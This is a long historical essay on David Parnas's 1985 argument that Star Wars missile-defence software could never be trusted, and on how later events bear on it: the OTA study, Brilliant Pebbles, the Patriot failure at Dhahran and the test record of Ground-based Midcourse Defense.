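# How David Parnas's 1985 argument against "Star Wars" software has held up

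## What Parnas claimed in 1985 and how his opponents answered

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. In a speech in March 1983, President Ronald Reagan had asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme was nicknamed "Star Wars" because many of the proposed weapons and sensors would orbit the Earth. Computers would have to run the battle. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel on that subject, arguing that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the programs. Several prominent computer scientists replied that he was wrong, or at least that he could not know he was right.

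The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel that Parnas left, described three chances to stop a ballistic missile. The first is the few minutes while its engines burn, when the missile is bright, large and fragile. The missile then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys among them, onto separate paths, and the second chance is the 20 to 30 minutes they coast through space. The third comes as the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and may last only 40 seconds. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed what the software had to do in that time: detect the attack, work out where it came from and where it was going, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, control each weapon, and judge whether each shot had worked. Software that does this is called battle-management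 software.

Parnas did not oppose military work. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He had also helped develop the software for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to build a second version of one of their real-time programs using the best academic methods, to see whether those methods worked in practice. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

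The Pentagon's SDI office appointed Parnas on 5 June 1985 to a panel on battle-management computing that paid its members $1,000 a day. He went to one meeting and resigned on 28 June. In his letter he told the office that scientists had a duty to answer Reagan that they had "no technological magic", and he enclosed eight short essays giving his reasons. A copy of the letter survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985), a folder of White House papers, because a member of the National Security Council staff passed it up to Admiral John Poindexter that September. Jacky had written about the software problem slightly earlier, in a June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* that he cites in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, but Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit the programme over it.

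### Why software can hide surprises

Parnas began with a difference between programs and older products of engineering. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of an analog system such as a steel beam, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the bending. An engineer who has tested a beam at 10 tonnes and at 20 can predict with some confidence how it will behave at 15, as long as it stays within its normal range. But a program that gives the right answer for the inputs 10 and 20 may fail at 15, because a branch in its code handles that input differently.

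The obvious remedy is to test every case, which engineers did with switching systems that had few possible states. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits and can test each small circuit completely. Software also has a vast number of states, but it lacks this repetition. A program whose behaviour depends on 32 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 4.3 billion combinations, which a tester running a million cases a second could finish in 72 minutes. With 64 conditions, the same tester would need more than half a million years.

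Parnas had spent much of his career on methods such as dividing a program into small modules and replacing the mathematics of continuous functions with mathematical logic. He reported that these methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, because the modules still affected one another in unexpected ways.

In Parnas's account, large programs come to work through trial and error. Companies release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers will accept, and users find many of the rest. The armed forces also corrected programs already in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. This process requires real use and time afterwards for repairs.

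### Six properties of the SDI software

Parnas then named six properties of the planned software and drew a consequence from each.

1. Nobody could know before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave. A program that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, for instance about how often to take a reading and which signals to discard as noise. An enemy could falsify some of them on the day, and Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.
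2. The computers would form a network, and an attacker might destroy or jam any part of it. Software that survives partial failure did exist. Parnas had seen it succeed only where engineers could predict the failures from experience, where failures were rare and independent of one another, where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions.
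3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to aircraft software went through ground tests and then through flights that came close to battle conditions, and bugs still turned up in battle.
4. The war would leave no time for repairs. Parnas put its length at 30 minutes in the typescript he sent to the Pentagon, and at 30 to 90 minutes in the printed version.
5. The computations had hard deadlines under an unknown load. Engineers usually guarantee deadlines by working out a schedule for the worst case in advance. Here the load depended on the number and type of targets, and the computing power on what the enemy had left intact, so nobody could say what the worst case was.
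6. The system would join many sensors and weapons, most of them with large programs of their own, and their makers would go on changing them separately for years. Every such change could upset the rest.

Of these problems, Parnas's argument depends mainly on the unknown enemy, the lack of a realistic test and the lack of time for repairs. Faster computers would ease the fifth problem and good management the sixth, and Parnas said in debate that his argument did not depend on the size of the software.

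### Four separate claims

Parnas's central claim, called the trust claim here, is that before an attack nobody could be confident that the software would work when first used. In the essays he wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The claim is about what people can know, and it allows that the software might work perfectly the first time.

Trust in the software mattered because Reagan wanted the United States to stop relying on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. Its leaders could give up that threat only if they were very sure of their defence. Parnas (1986) wrote in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that an untrustworthy SDI "will not allow us to abandon deterrence". Reagan's goal would therefore fail even if the program happened to be flawless, if no one could trust it. As a standard for trust, Parnas offered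 the confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns.

Parnas sometimes went further than this careful version. In his letter, he wrote that the type of system under study could not achieve the goals. He told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing, and that he did not believe anybody would build the system. His essays make a milder prediction which, unlike the trust claim, has a time limit. He wrote that he could not build the system even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, and that "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact." His reason was that good software design depends on experience with similar systems, and nobody had any experience of SDI battle management.

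Parnas also denied that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification would make the SDI software reliable. By artificial intelligence he mostly meant the then-fashionable method of interviewing human experts and encoding their rules of thumb. Programmers add a rule to such a program each time it fails, and nobody can tell where it will fail next. He also doubted that there were any human experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight. In automatic programming, a computer writes the program from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Parnas regarded the term as a grand name for programming in a higher-level language. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he knew of no way to prove anything about a program whose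 hardware was failing in unknown ways.

Some of Parnas's argument concerns the software techniques of 1985, which can improve, but the rest would still apply however good the tools became. Automatic programming and program verification both need a specification, and Parnas argued that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one for SDI. Even a perfect proof would therefore show only that the software did what somebody had guessed it should do.

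Parnas's last claim was a reply to colleagues who had told him they knew the software was impossible but hoped the programme would pay for good research. He said that the SDI office was a poor judge of research, that nobody on its panel had built battle-management software, and that everyone on it would profit if the work continued. The panel partly agreed about the office's limits, advising it to hire outside contractors as technical managers wherever it could not recruit people of the right calibre.

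### The panel's answer: build it in independent parts

Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology stayed on. In July Seitz had told reporters that he was not convinced either way. By December the Eastport Study Group had concluded that the software was within reach of technology that "could be developed within the next several years", provided that the system was designed differently. The Pentagon's contractors had designed the weapons and sensors first and left the software to be added later. The panel thought those designs would probably fail because they required software too sophisticated to test adequately.

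The panel proposed a hierarchy like an army's chain of command. Small battle groups of satellites would track and shoot at the missiles near them, pass short summaries upward, and act without detailed orders from above. This would waste some shots, since two platforms might fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, the design needed about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination would, which the panel considered a small loss in exchange for simpler software.

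The panel's best argument concerns testing. It pointed out that the United States trusted its own missiles, even though nobody could rehearse a full-scale nuclear attack, because the missiles are independent. If a missile type has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large salvo to hit, since one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If the defence were built from independent groups and each group were tested, the same inference should hold for the whole. Different manufacturers could supply the groups, making shared errors unlikely.

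The inference is sound only to the extent that the failures are independent. If each of 1,000 interceptors works with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, about 800 will work, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or roughly 13. If instead they all work unless a common fault, with a probability of 0.2, disables every one, the average is still 800, but either all 1,000 work or none do.

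In December 1985, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs (Gordon 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). His first and third properties explain why. An unforeseen decoy can fool every battle group that relies on the same assumptions about decoys, no matter who built the group, and testing one group against the wrong decoys gives a wrong figure for all of them. The comparison with American missiles is imperfect because a missile's target city cannot change its appearance on the day of the attack.

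The panel also conceded that the software would contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and that some valuable coordination between the groups could be checked only by simulation. It expected no "magic bullet" from automatic programming, verification or artificial intelligence, a position close to Parnas's own claim about such tools.

### McCarthy's answer: no law forbids it

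John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that Parnas and his allies were passing off a political opinion as computer science. In a letter of 31 July 1985, part of a small campaign directed at members of Congress, McCarthy (1985) offered a counterexample. AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching had 50 million lines, against the 6 to 10 million instructions that an earlier official study had estimated for SDI, and 14,000 interconnections against 4,500. It had worked from the moment AT&T switched it on, without ever having been through a "battle". (In an earlier draft McCarthy had put the telephone program at about the same length as the SDI software.)

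Those drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985), make the more general argument. McCarthy wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons, so he argued that the requirements were "completely unknown" and that it was too early to call them impossible. He suggested that programmers could write a program that simulated the enemy and prove theorems about how the defence behaved against it. He also noted that the attacker's decoys and other devices would themselves depend on programs that were hard to debug, a point critics tended to pass over.

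This is a strong reply to the claim that such software can never work, but Parnas's claim about trust does not rest on any theorem about large programs. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T's Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network to the same Senate subcommittee as an example of a system more reliable than its parts. Parnas replied that people had used the network extensively and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

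Parnas and McCarthy agreed that some requirements were unknown but drew opposite conclusions. McCarthy was thinking mainly of the American half of the problem, which designers would settle as the project took shape, while Parnas was thinking of the Soviet half, which would stay open until the missiles flew. McCarthy did write that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, but a proof about a simulated enemy applies only to the enemy its authors imagined.

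### Simulation and the space shuttle

The SDI office gave its own answer within two weeks of the resignation. Commander James Offutt, the official to whom Parnas had addressed his letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing methods of writing software would not be reliable enough. He said SDI was a research programme that aimed for realistic testing by computer simulation. The panel then worked out how to do this. Several independent teams would build simulators and check them against one another, and operators would feed simulated attacks into satellites already in orbit to see how the real equipment responded. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, later made the boldest version of the argument. It claimed that because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, commanders can test it under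 realistic conditions whenever they like.

That is true of the computer, but it leaves out the people who write the simulation. They will find many errors by running thousands of simulated battles, including some too dangerous to stage, but they cannot include a countermeasure they have not thought of. Parnas could point to military aircraft, whose software showed new bugs in combat even after flight tests far more realistic than any simulation. The panel wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing, and that new sensors commonly produced surprises when first used.

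The two sides debated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist critical of SDI, argued against Seitz and Cohen. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas and recounts the best-remembered exchange. Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, whereas no president can telephone Moscow to delay a nuclear war.

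Both sides had already drawn on the shuttle's record. Parnas had cited a software fault that delayed one flight as evidence that testing misses errors. The panel had cited such delays to show that errors can be harmless, since no fault had ever appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. Cohen's example was better than the quick retort suggests, because nobody could stop a shuttle for repairs after liftoff, and astronauts had trusted the software on its first flight into orbit. But the software only had to deal with gravity and the atmosphere, which engineers had measured and which do not adapt.

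Some of Parnas's opponents wanted less from SDI than Reagan did. The panel expected early versions to make a Soviet attack more uncertain, and hoped that by the first decade of the twenty-first century no Soviet planner could count on success. McCarthy thought partial protection was good in itself. The trust claim does not count against these aims, since a defence that might work can make an attacker hesitate. McCarthy even granted something very like the trust claim in his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (September 1985), written for an online forum on computer risks. To calm the fear that the Soviet Union would strike before the defence was ready, he wrote that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps "no-one will be able to be sure that it is that good".

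## The end of SDI and the first tests of missile defences, 1986 to 2002

In its spending law for 1986, Congress ordered the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory agency on science, to study SDI, including whether anyone could produce the software that SDI needed. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel, though the agency alone was responsible for the conclusions.

### A second opinion on the software

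The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) is much closer to Parnas's view than to Seitz's. The agency saw a significant probability, "one large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance, such as stopping only 1,000 warheads when the system was designed to destroy 10,000. It also expected that there would "always be irresolvable questions" about how dependable the software was.

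The agency reached its conclusion partly by comparing SDI with the telephone network and Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence that was never used in battle. It listed seven features that large, dependable computer systems tend to have and checked each system for them.

| What makes a system dependable | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hard use in real conditions | Yes | No | No |
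| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple design | Yes | Unclear | Not yet known |
| A carefully controlled development process | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

McCarthy offered the telephone network as a counterexample, a huge program that had supposedly worked from the moment AT&T switched it on. But people who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems told Congress in writing that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, and that new software arrives with about one error in every thousand lines. The network keeps working because engineers can reroute calls or put the old switch back while they make repairs.

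The entry for stable requirements also matters, because each new Soviet countermeasure would force the Americans to revise their software. Moscow would therefore partly control how often the software changed, and every change could introduce new errors. The agency thought repairs made after each test might cause the next one to fail, so that the system never passed even its peacetime tests. This is more pessimistic than the claim about trust, under which a system could pass every test and still deserve no confidence.

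The agency was also skeptical of the Eastport panel's proposal for loosely coordinated battle groups. It agreed that simpler coordination might make the software more dependable, but nobody could measure by how much. The panel had not released the analysis behind its estimate that the design would need only 20 percent more shots. A group that reliably exchanges a little tracking data needs nearly the same communications software as one that exchanges a lot, so cutting the traffic would not reduce the programming much.

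Still, the agency did not go as far as Parnas on two points. It expected no substantial improvement "in the foreseeable future", whereas he had said there would never be one. It also took seriously the argument that a defence the United States could not be sure would work might still deter the Soviet Union, which could not be sure it would fail. The agency wrote that the risk of a software failure "might seem acceptable" for a small first system.

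The SDI office replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had already deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences without testing either system completely. The Heritage Foundation listed the agency's finding among the critics' "incorrect assertions". Aegis was a fair example of a complex system that commanders trusted before it had fought a major battle. But a ship's software can be corrected between engagements, and the agency did not regard the success of Aegis as settled. The agency's own case was weak in one respect, because it could not quantify its "significant probability" and relied on an informed judgement from past projects.

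### From a shield to Brilliant Pebbles

By then the SDI office no longer planned to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles from the start. In 1987 it proposed to build the defence in three phases, and only the third was supposed to achieve that. The first was meant to make Soviet planners less confident of the result of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this first phase might destroy from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads, even if production went extraordinarily fast.

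Physics and cost had both shaped the plans. Lasers and other beam weapons were too immature for an early system, so the office turned to hit-to-kill interceptors, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. The first design put about ten interceptors in each of its orbiting satellites, called "garages". *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) reports that the estimated cost of the first phase rose from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion by April 1988. The garages were also easy targets, since one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy all the interceptors in a garage.

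Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed replacing the garages with thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately. Each would have its own sensors and computer, and would find and hit its target "with no external supervision or coaching". Wood called them Brilliant Pebbles. He thought about 7,000 would be reasonable and hoped that mass production would bring the price down to $100,000 apiece. He expected the problems of complexity, reliability and testability to become manageable "or else vanish entirely". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported in April 1989 that some officials regarded the scheme as the programme's last chance.

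Several groups reviewed the idea that year. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, found no technological "show-stopper" but warned of serious countermeasures. It thought that autonomous interceptors would waste some shots, and that buying extra interceptors would probably cost less than building a central battle manager. The Eastport panel had recommended the same trade-off in 1985.

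The Pebbles were only partly a trial of the design that Parnas's opponents wanted. The Eastport panel had counted on different manufacturers to make different mistakes, but the Pebbles were to be mass-produced copies. Testing one would reveal a lot about how often the hardware broke down, but a programming error or a wrong assumption about Soviet rockets would be in all of them. The idea of full autonomy also did not last. By 1991 the plan was for the Pebbles to wait for a human to authorise an attack, then communicate with one another to divide up the targets.

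The Brilliant Pebbles trials never got far enough to settle anything about the software. On the first flight, in August 1990, an explosive bolt fired too early and the radio link with the test package failed after 81 seconds. On the third, in October 1992, the booster broke up and safety officers destroyed it 55 seconds after launch. Neither flight was meant to hit anything, and a trial of a decentralised defence would have needed many Pebbles choosing among many targets.

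### Why the programme ended

In January 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI towards defending against limited attacks: an accidental launch, an unauthorised one, or a few missiles from a smaller country. The new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, still relied on Brilliant Pebbles, which were to be based in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based defences, and in 1991 Congress left the Pebbles out of the first system it asked for, which was to have 100 ground-based interceptors at a single site.

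Henry Cooper, who ran the SDI office, kept funding interceptors in space. At a hearing in April 1992, Senator Sam Nunn accused him of underfunding the ground-based system to do so, and Congress then cut the money for the space interceptors. In May 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. On 1 December it ordered an end to all remaining work on Brilliant Pebbles, citing the budget.

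Software had at most a small direct part in this. Baucom, a Missile Defense Agency historian with evident sympathy for the Pebbles, blames Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. The documents he quotes support this, since they are about the treaty, deployment dates and money. The nearest thing to a software objection came from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), who reported in March 1992 that estimates of the Pebbles' effectiveness came from computer simulations that relied on many unproven assumptions. Baucom thinks the report may have hardened Nunn's attitude. Cooper largely accepted the finding but replied that simulation was normal engineering practice at that stage, and that data from tests would replace the assumptions over time.

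SDI had abandoned the orbiting "garages" for interceptors because they were expensive and vulnerable to attack, and unsolved physics problems had delayed its lasers. The end of the Cold War then removed the main reason for defending against thousands of warheads at once. Political choices determined what happened to the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors, which by 1992 were competing for money with a ground-based system that Congress preferred.

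SDI's cancellation is poor evidence about Parnas's argument. He correctly predicted that nobody would build the system, but he expected the software to be the obstacle. His twenty-year forecast assumed that he could have all the resources he wanted, which nobody ever had. His claim about trust concerned a finished system just before an attack, and the United States never had one. The cancellation doesn't support his opponents either, because it left their claims untested too.

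The research had some useful results. Engineers from the SDI office used technology developed for the Pebbles in Clementine, a small probe that mapped the Moon in 1994, and the Pentagon kept a programme of interceptors that collide with their targets above the atmosphere. The office put much less money into software research. Of about $276 million that it had committed to battle management by mid-1987, the Office of Technology Assessment counted $78 million for simulations and the technology to run them, $4.6 million for program verification and $2.5 million for new methods of software engineering. These figures exclude money from other agencies, but they give some support to Parnas's complaint that the office judged research poorly.

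### The clock at Dhahran

While Congress was arguing over the Pebbles, a much smaller missile defence, Patriot, was used in the Gulf War of 1991. The US Army had intended this mobile air-defence system for Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. It expected crews to run Patriot for a few hours in one place and then move on. In the Gulf, crews kept it in fixed positions against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound, and some left it on for days.

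GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains what went wrong at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. When the radar picked up an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time to predict where it would be next. The computer then looked only inside a window around that point, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds in 24-bit registers. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the computer lost about 95 billionths of a second with every tick.

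The error was tiny, but it grew for as long as the machine stayed on. After one hour the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds and the window by about 7 metres. The window was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 137 metres after 20 hours, enough to miss a Scud altogether. On 25 February 1991 the battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. By then the clock had lost about a third of a second, and the window was off by 687 metres. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky, the battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

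The Army already knew about the fault. Israeli crews had recorded data from their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Israelis reported that the window had moved by 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target, and did not work out how long that would take. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

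Parnas had described this kind of repair by trial and error. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the crisis and the war. Once the correction for this fault was written, it took ten days to deliver, whereas an SDI battle would have lasted perhaps half an hour.

Dhahran is limited evidence about SDI, though. The failure did not result from a clever enemy move, and the Army could have found the fault in peacetime by leaving a Patriot switched on for a day. It did run an endurance test after the war. Patriot was also working far outside the conditions its designers had planned for, at short range and against a few missiles at a time. Those unplanned conditions arguably fit Parnas's worry, but the case shows how easily engineers overlook something they could have tested, which is a more ordinary failing than the one the trust claim describes.

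### Six hits in twenty attempts

Tests of long-range defence, meanwhile, were still attempts to hit single targets. By 2001 the United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on missile defence of all kinds. Bowyer quotes a count of 20 hit-to-kill attempts over the previous 15 years, of which six succeeded. Three of the first seven attempts were hits, compared with three of the 13 made in the last five years. The record was not improving, though the numbers are small and the tests differed.

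An interceptor can miss for many reasons besides faulty battle-management software. In a $100 million test in July 2000, the interceptor's final stage did not deploy properly, so the test provided no information about how well the system could pick out a warhead. More important for Parnas's argument, according to the same count, no test had used an uncooperative target, one that manoeuvres or hides behind decoys, and none had used a real battle-management system to combine data from several kinds of sensor. The July 2000 test was meant to include one decoy, about ten times brighter than the warhead, but the decoy also failed to deploy.

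A fraud allegation also arose over software meant to tell warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked for the defence contractor TRW, alleged that the company knew its software was much worse at the task than it had told the government. Bowyer reports that one Pentagon criminal investigator saw "absolute irrefutable scientific proof" that the technology did not work. A team that examined the allegations disagreed, calling the programs well designed and saying they would work properly provided that the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys the enemy would use.

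Even if the favourable review was right that TRW's programs met their specification, the condition it attached supports a central part of Parnas's case, because the specification was a guess about an adversary's weapons.

### Does a smaller attack change the argument?

In 2000, when President Bill Clinton was considering a national missile defence against a small attack, people revived Parnas's eight essays and argued that all of them still applied. Two years later Bowyer, who taught the 1985 debate to computing students, judged Parnas's technical argument "essentially correct". In Bowyer's deliberately oversimplified summary, Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that it could be built.

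But Bowyer noticed that people who accept Parnas's argument about a Soviet attack often feel that a defence against a handful of missiles might be feasible, even though it is unclear why the number of missiles should matter if the argument holds in principle. Bowyer's explanation is that a country could build in spare capacity by buying far more interceptors than a small attack requires, just as engineers make a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Nobody could imagine doing that against tens of thousands of warheads.

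The answer works for some kinds of failure. Suppose each interceptor misses one time in five, independently of the others. If the defence fires four at a warhead, the chance that all of them miss is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. That takes 20 interceptors against five warheads, which a rich country can afford, but 40,000 against 10,000 warheads.

If there is also a 5 percent chance of a common fault, such as a decoy that fools every interceptor in the same way, the chance that a given warhead gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁴, or about 5.2 percent. Firing ten interceptors instead of four lowers this to 5 percent, and firing more cannot lower it further. Decoys also increase the number of interceptors needed. If each of the five warheads travels with nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell from it, the defence must shoot at 50 objects, which takes 200 interceptors instead of 20.

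A small attack would not overload the defence and would make random breakdowns tolerable, but the defenders would still lack knowledge of the enemy. Bowyer allows for this, adding that the answer depends on the attack's sophistication as well as its size. A smaller country may have cruder decoys and fewer chances to test them, which would help the defence, but the defenders would have to know this before the attack.

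A better reason the smaller project seems more reasonable is that it requires less trust. Reagan wanted a defence good enough to replace the threat of retaliation, but a country that keeps its nuclear deterrent can accept a defence it only partly trusts. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, argued in 2001 that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate, and he expected to deploy some systems before their testing was complete.

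## Missile defences in service, from 2002 to Golden Dome

In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian defences against long-range missiles for 30 years. Bush wanted protection against missiles that North Korea, Iran and Iraq might build, and set a deadline of 2004. The resulting system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), tries to hit warheads as they coast through space. Its job is far smaller than the one Reagan gave SDI, and it has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

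To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual rule of "fly before you buy". The Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the SDI office, put most of the interceptors in their silos before any of the same design had hit a target in a test. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a panel of physicists and engineers, describes both decisions. GMD is still the only defence of the American mainland against intercontinental missiles. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's senior official for space policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that it was "very limited" and designed with a small North Korean attack in mind (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

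### Eleven hits in 20 tests

The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests of GMD since 1999, or 55 percent. Other counts differ slightly. American Machinist's *US Missile Defense Reports Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) gave the latest hit as the system's 13th. The record may be improving. In about 2014, Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, reported eight hits in 16 attempts in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. If both her count and the Society's are right, GMD hit its target in three of the next four tests. But with only 20 tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

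The latest intercept came on 11 December 2023, when an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*. Such missiles are slower than the intercontinental ones that GMD is meant to stop. In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency flew a target that imitated an intercontinental missile, but GMD only simulated the intercept, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Motor problems have delayed a replacement interceptor by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. Heath Collins (2026), the agency's director, told Congress to expect the new interceptor's first complete flight tests in 2029.

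The tests have been easier than a real attack would be. Crews in missile-defence tests typically know the target's arrival time to within a few hours. For every successful GMD intercept, the agency chose a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two of the tests used targets of intercontinental range. When the agency has included decoys, it has made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. It has fired two interceptors at the same target only once, and has never tested GMD against several missiles at once.

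The Missile Defense Agency disputed the physicists' conclusions when the first version of their study appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). By 2021 the agency counted 92 hits in 112 attempts across all its programmes and said the tests had given it confidence in defences at every range. But at most 20 of those attempts involved GMD, and the rest involved systems that defend against shorter-range missiles.

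DOT&E accepts that GMD can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures if all of its sensors are working. But it has warned every year since 2021 that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them.

In 1985 the SDI office hoped that simulation would make up for tests it could not hold. Forty years later the agency still lacks a full simulation of its defences. It was developing one but cut the funding in 2024. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. GAO found in 2018 that the simulations the agency had then relied on optimistic models of GMD's performance and a simplified picture of the battle.

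### How much four shots help

GMD's operators would compensate for an unreliable interceptor by firing four or five at each target. If each works 55 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96.

This calculation follows the Eastport panel's reasoning about independent parts, and it makes a mediocre interceptor look rather good. The odds are worse against the ten-missile attack that the American Physical Society considered. Four shots at each missile would use 40 of the 44 interceptors, even if the enemy used no decoys, and the chance of stopping all ten missiles would be 0.959¹⁰, or about 66 percent.

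Now suppose that a common fault makes every interceptor miss one time in five. To produce the same 55 percent record, each interceptor must work about 69 percent of the time when the fault is absent (0.55 ÷ 0.8). The chance that at least one of four hits is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.31⁴) ≈ 0.79.

If every failure had a common cause, four shots would be no better than one, and the figure would be 55 percent. A record of single shots can't show which of these cases is true. Engineers can investigate each miss and repair shared defects, but only those that a test has exposed.

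A decoy that no test has included cannot have lowered the 55 percent. To illustrate the trust claim with numbers, suppose there were a 30 percent chance that the enemy had a decoy that fooled every interceptor. The original 96 percent would then fall to 67 percent. The 30 percent is invented, because nobody can measure the real figure on a test range when it depends on what the enemy has built.

In November 2017 Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at the airport in Riyadh, and a Saudi battery launched five Patriot interceptors at it. Evidence collected afterwards suggests that the warhead flew over all five and exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all five would miss only 3 percent of the time, so either the interceptors were probably much worse than that or something made them fail together.

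### Defences that have worked in war

Unlike GMD, which nobody has ever fired at an enemy, defences against shorter-range weapons have been used extensively in combat. Israel uses Iron Dome against rockets and Arrow against ballistic missiles. The United States has Patriot, the longer-range THAAD system, and Aegis ships, which fire SM-3 interceptors. The results of these systems and the quality of the evidence vary considerably.

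| Defence | Reported result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Gulf War, 1991 | At least 28 misses in 29 attempts | Independent analysts cited by Slayton |
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | 9 of 9 missiles that threatened defended sites | US Army |
| Iron Dome | 80–90% of the rockets it engages | Claims cited by the American Physical Society |
| Israeli and US defences, April 2024 | 60–80% of the ballistic missiles that reached them | American Physical Society, from outside analysis |
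| US and partner defences, Iran war, 2026 | No rate given; "exactly as intended" | Missile Defense Agency |

The defence's success rate in April 2024 depends heavily on which missiles are counted. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, but roughly half failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count as hits. Treating every missile that didn't hit its target as a success for the defence would give a rate above 90 percent.

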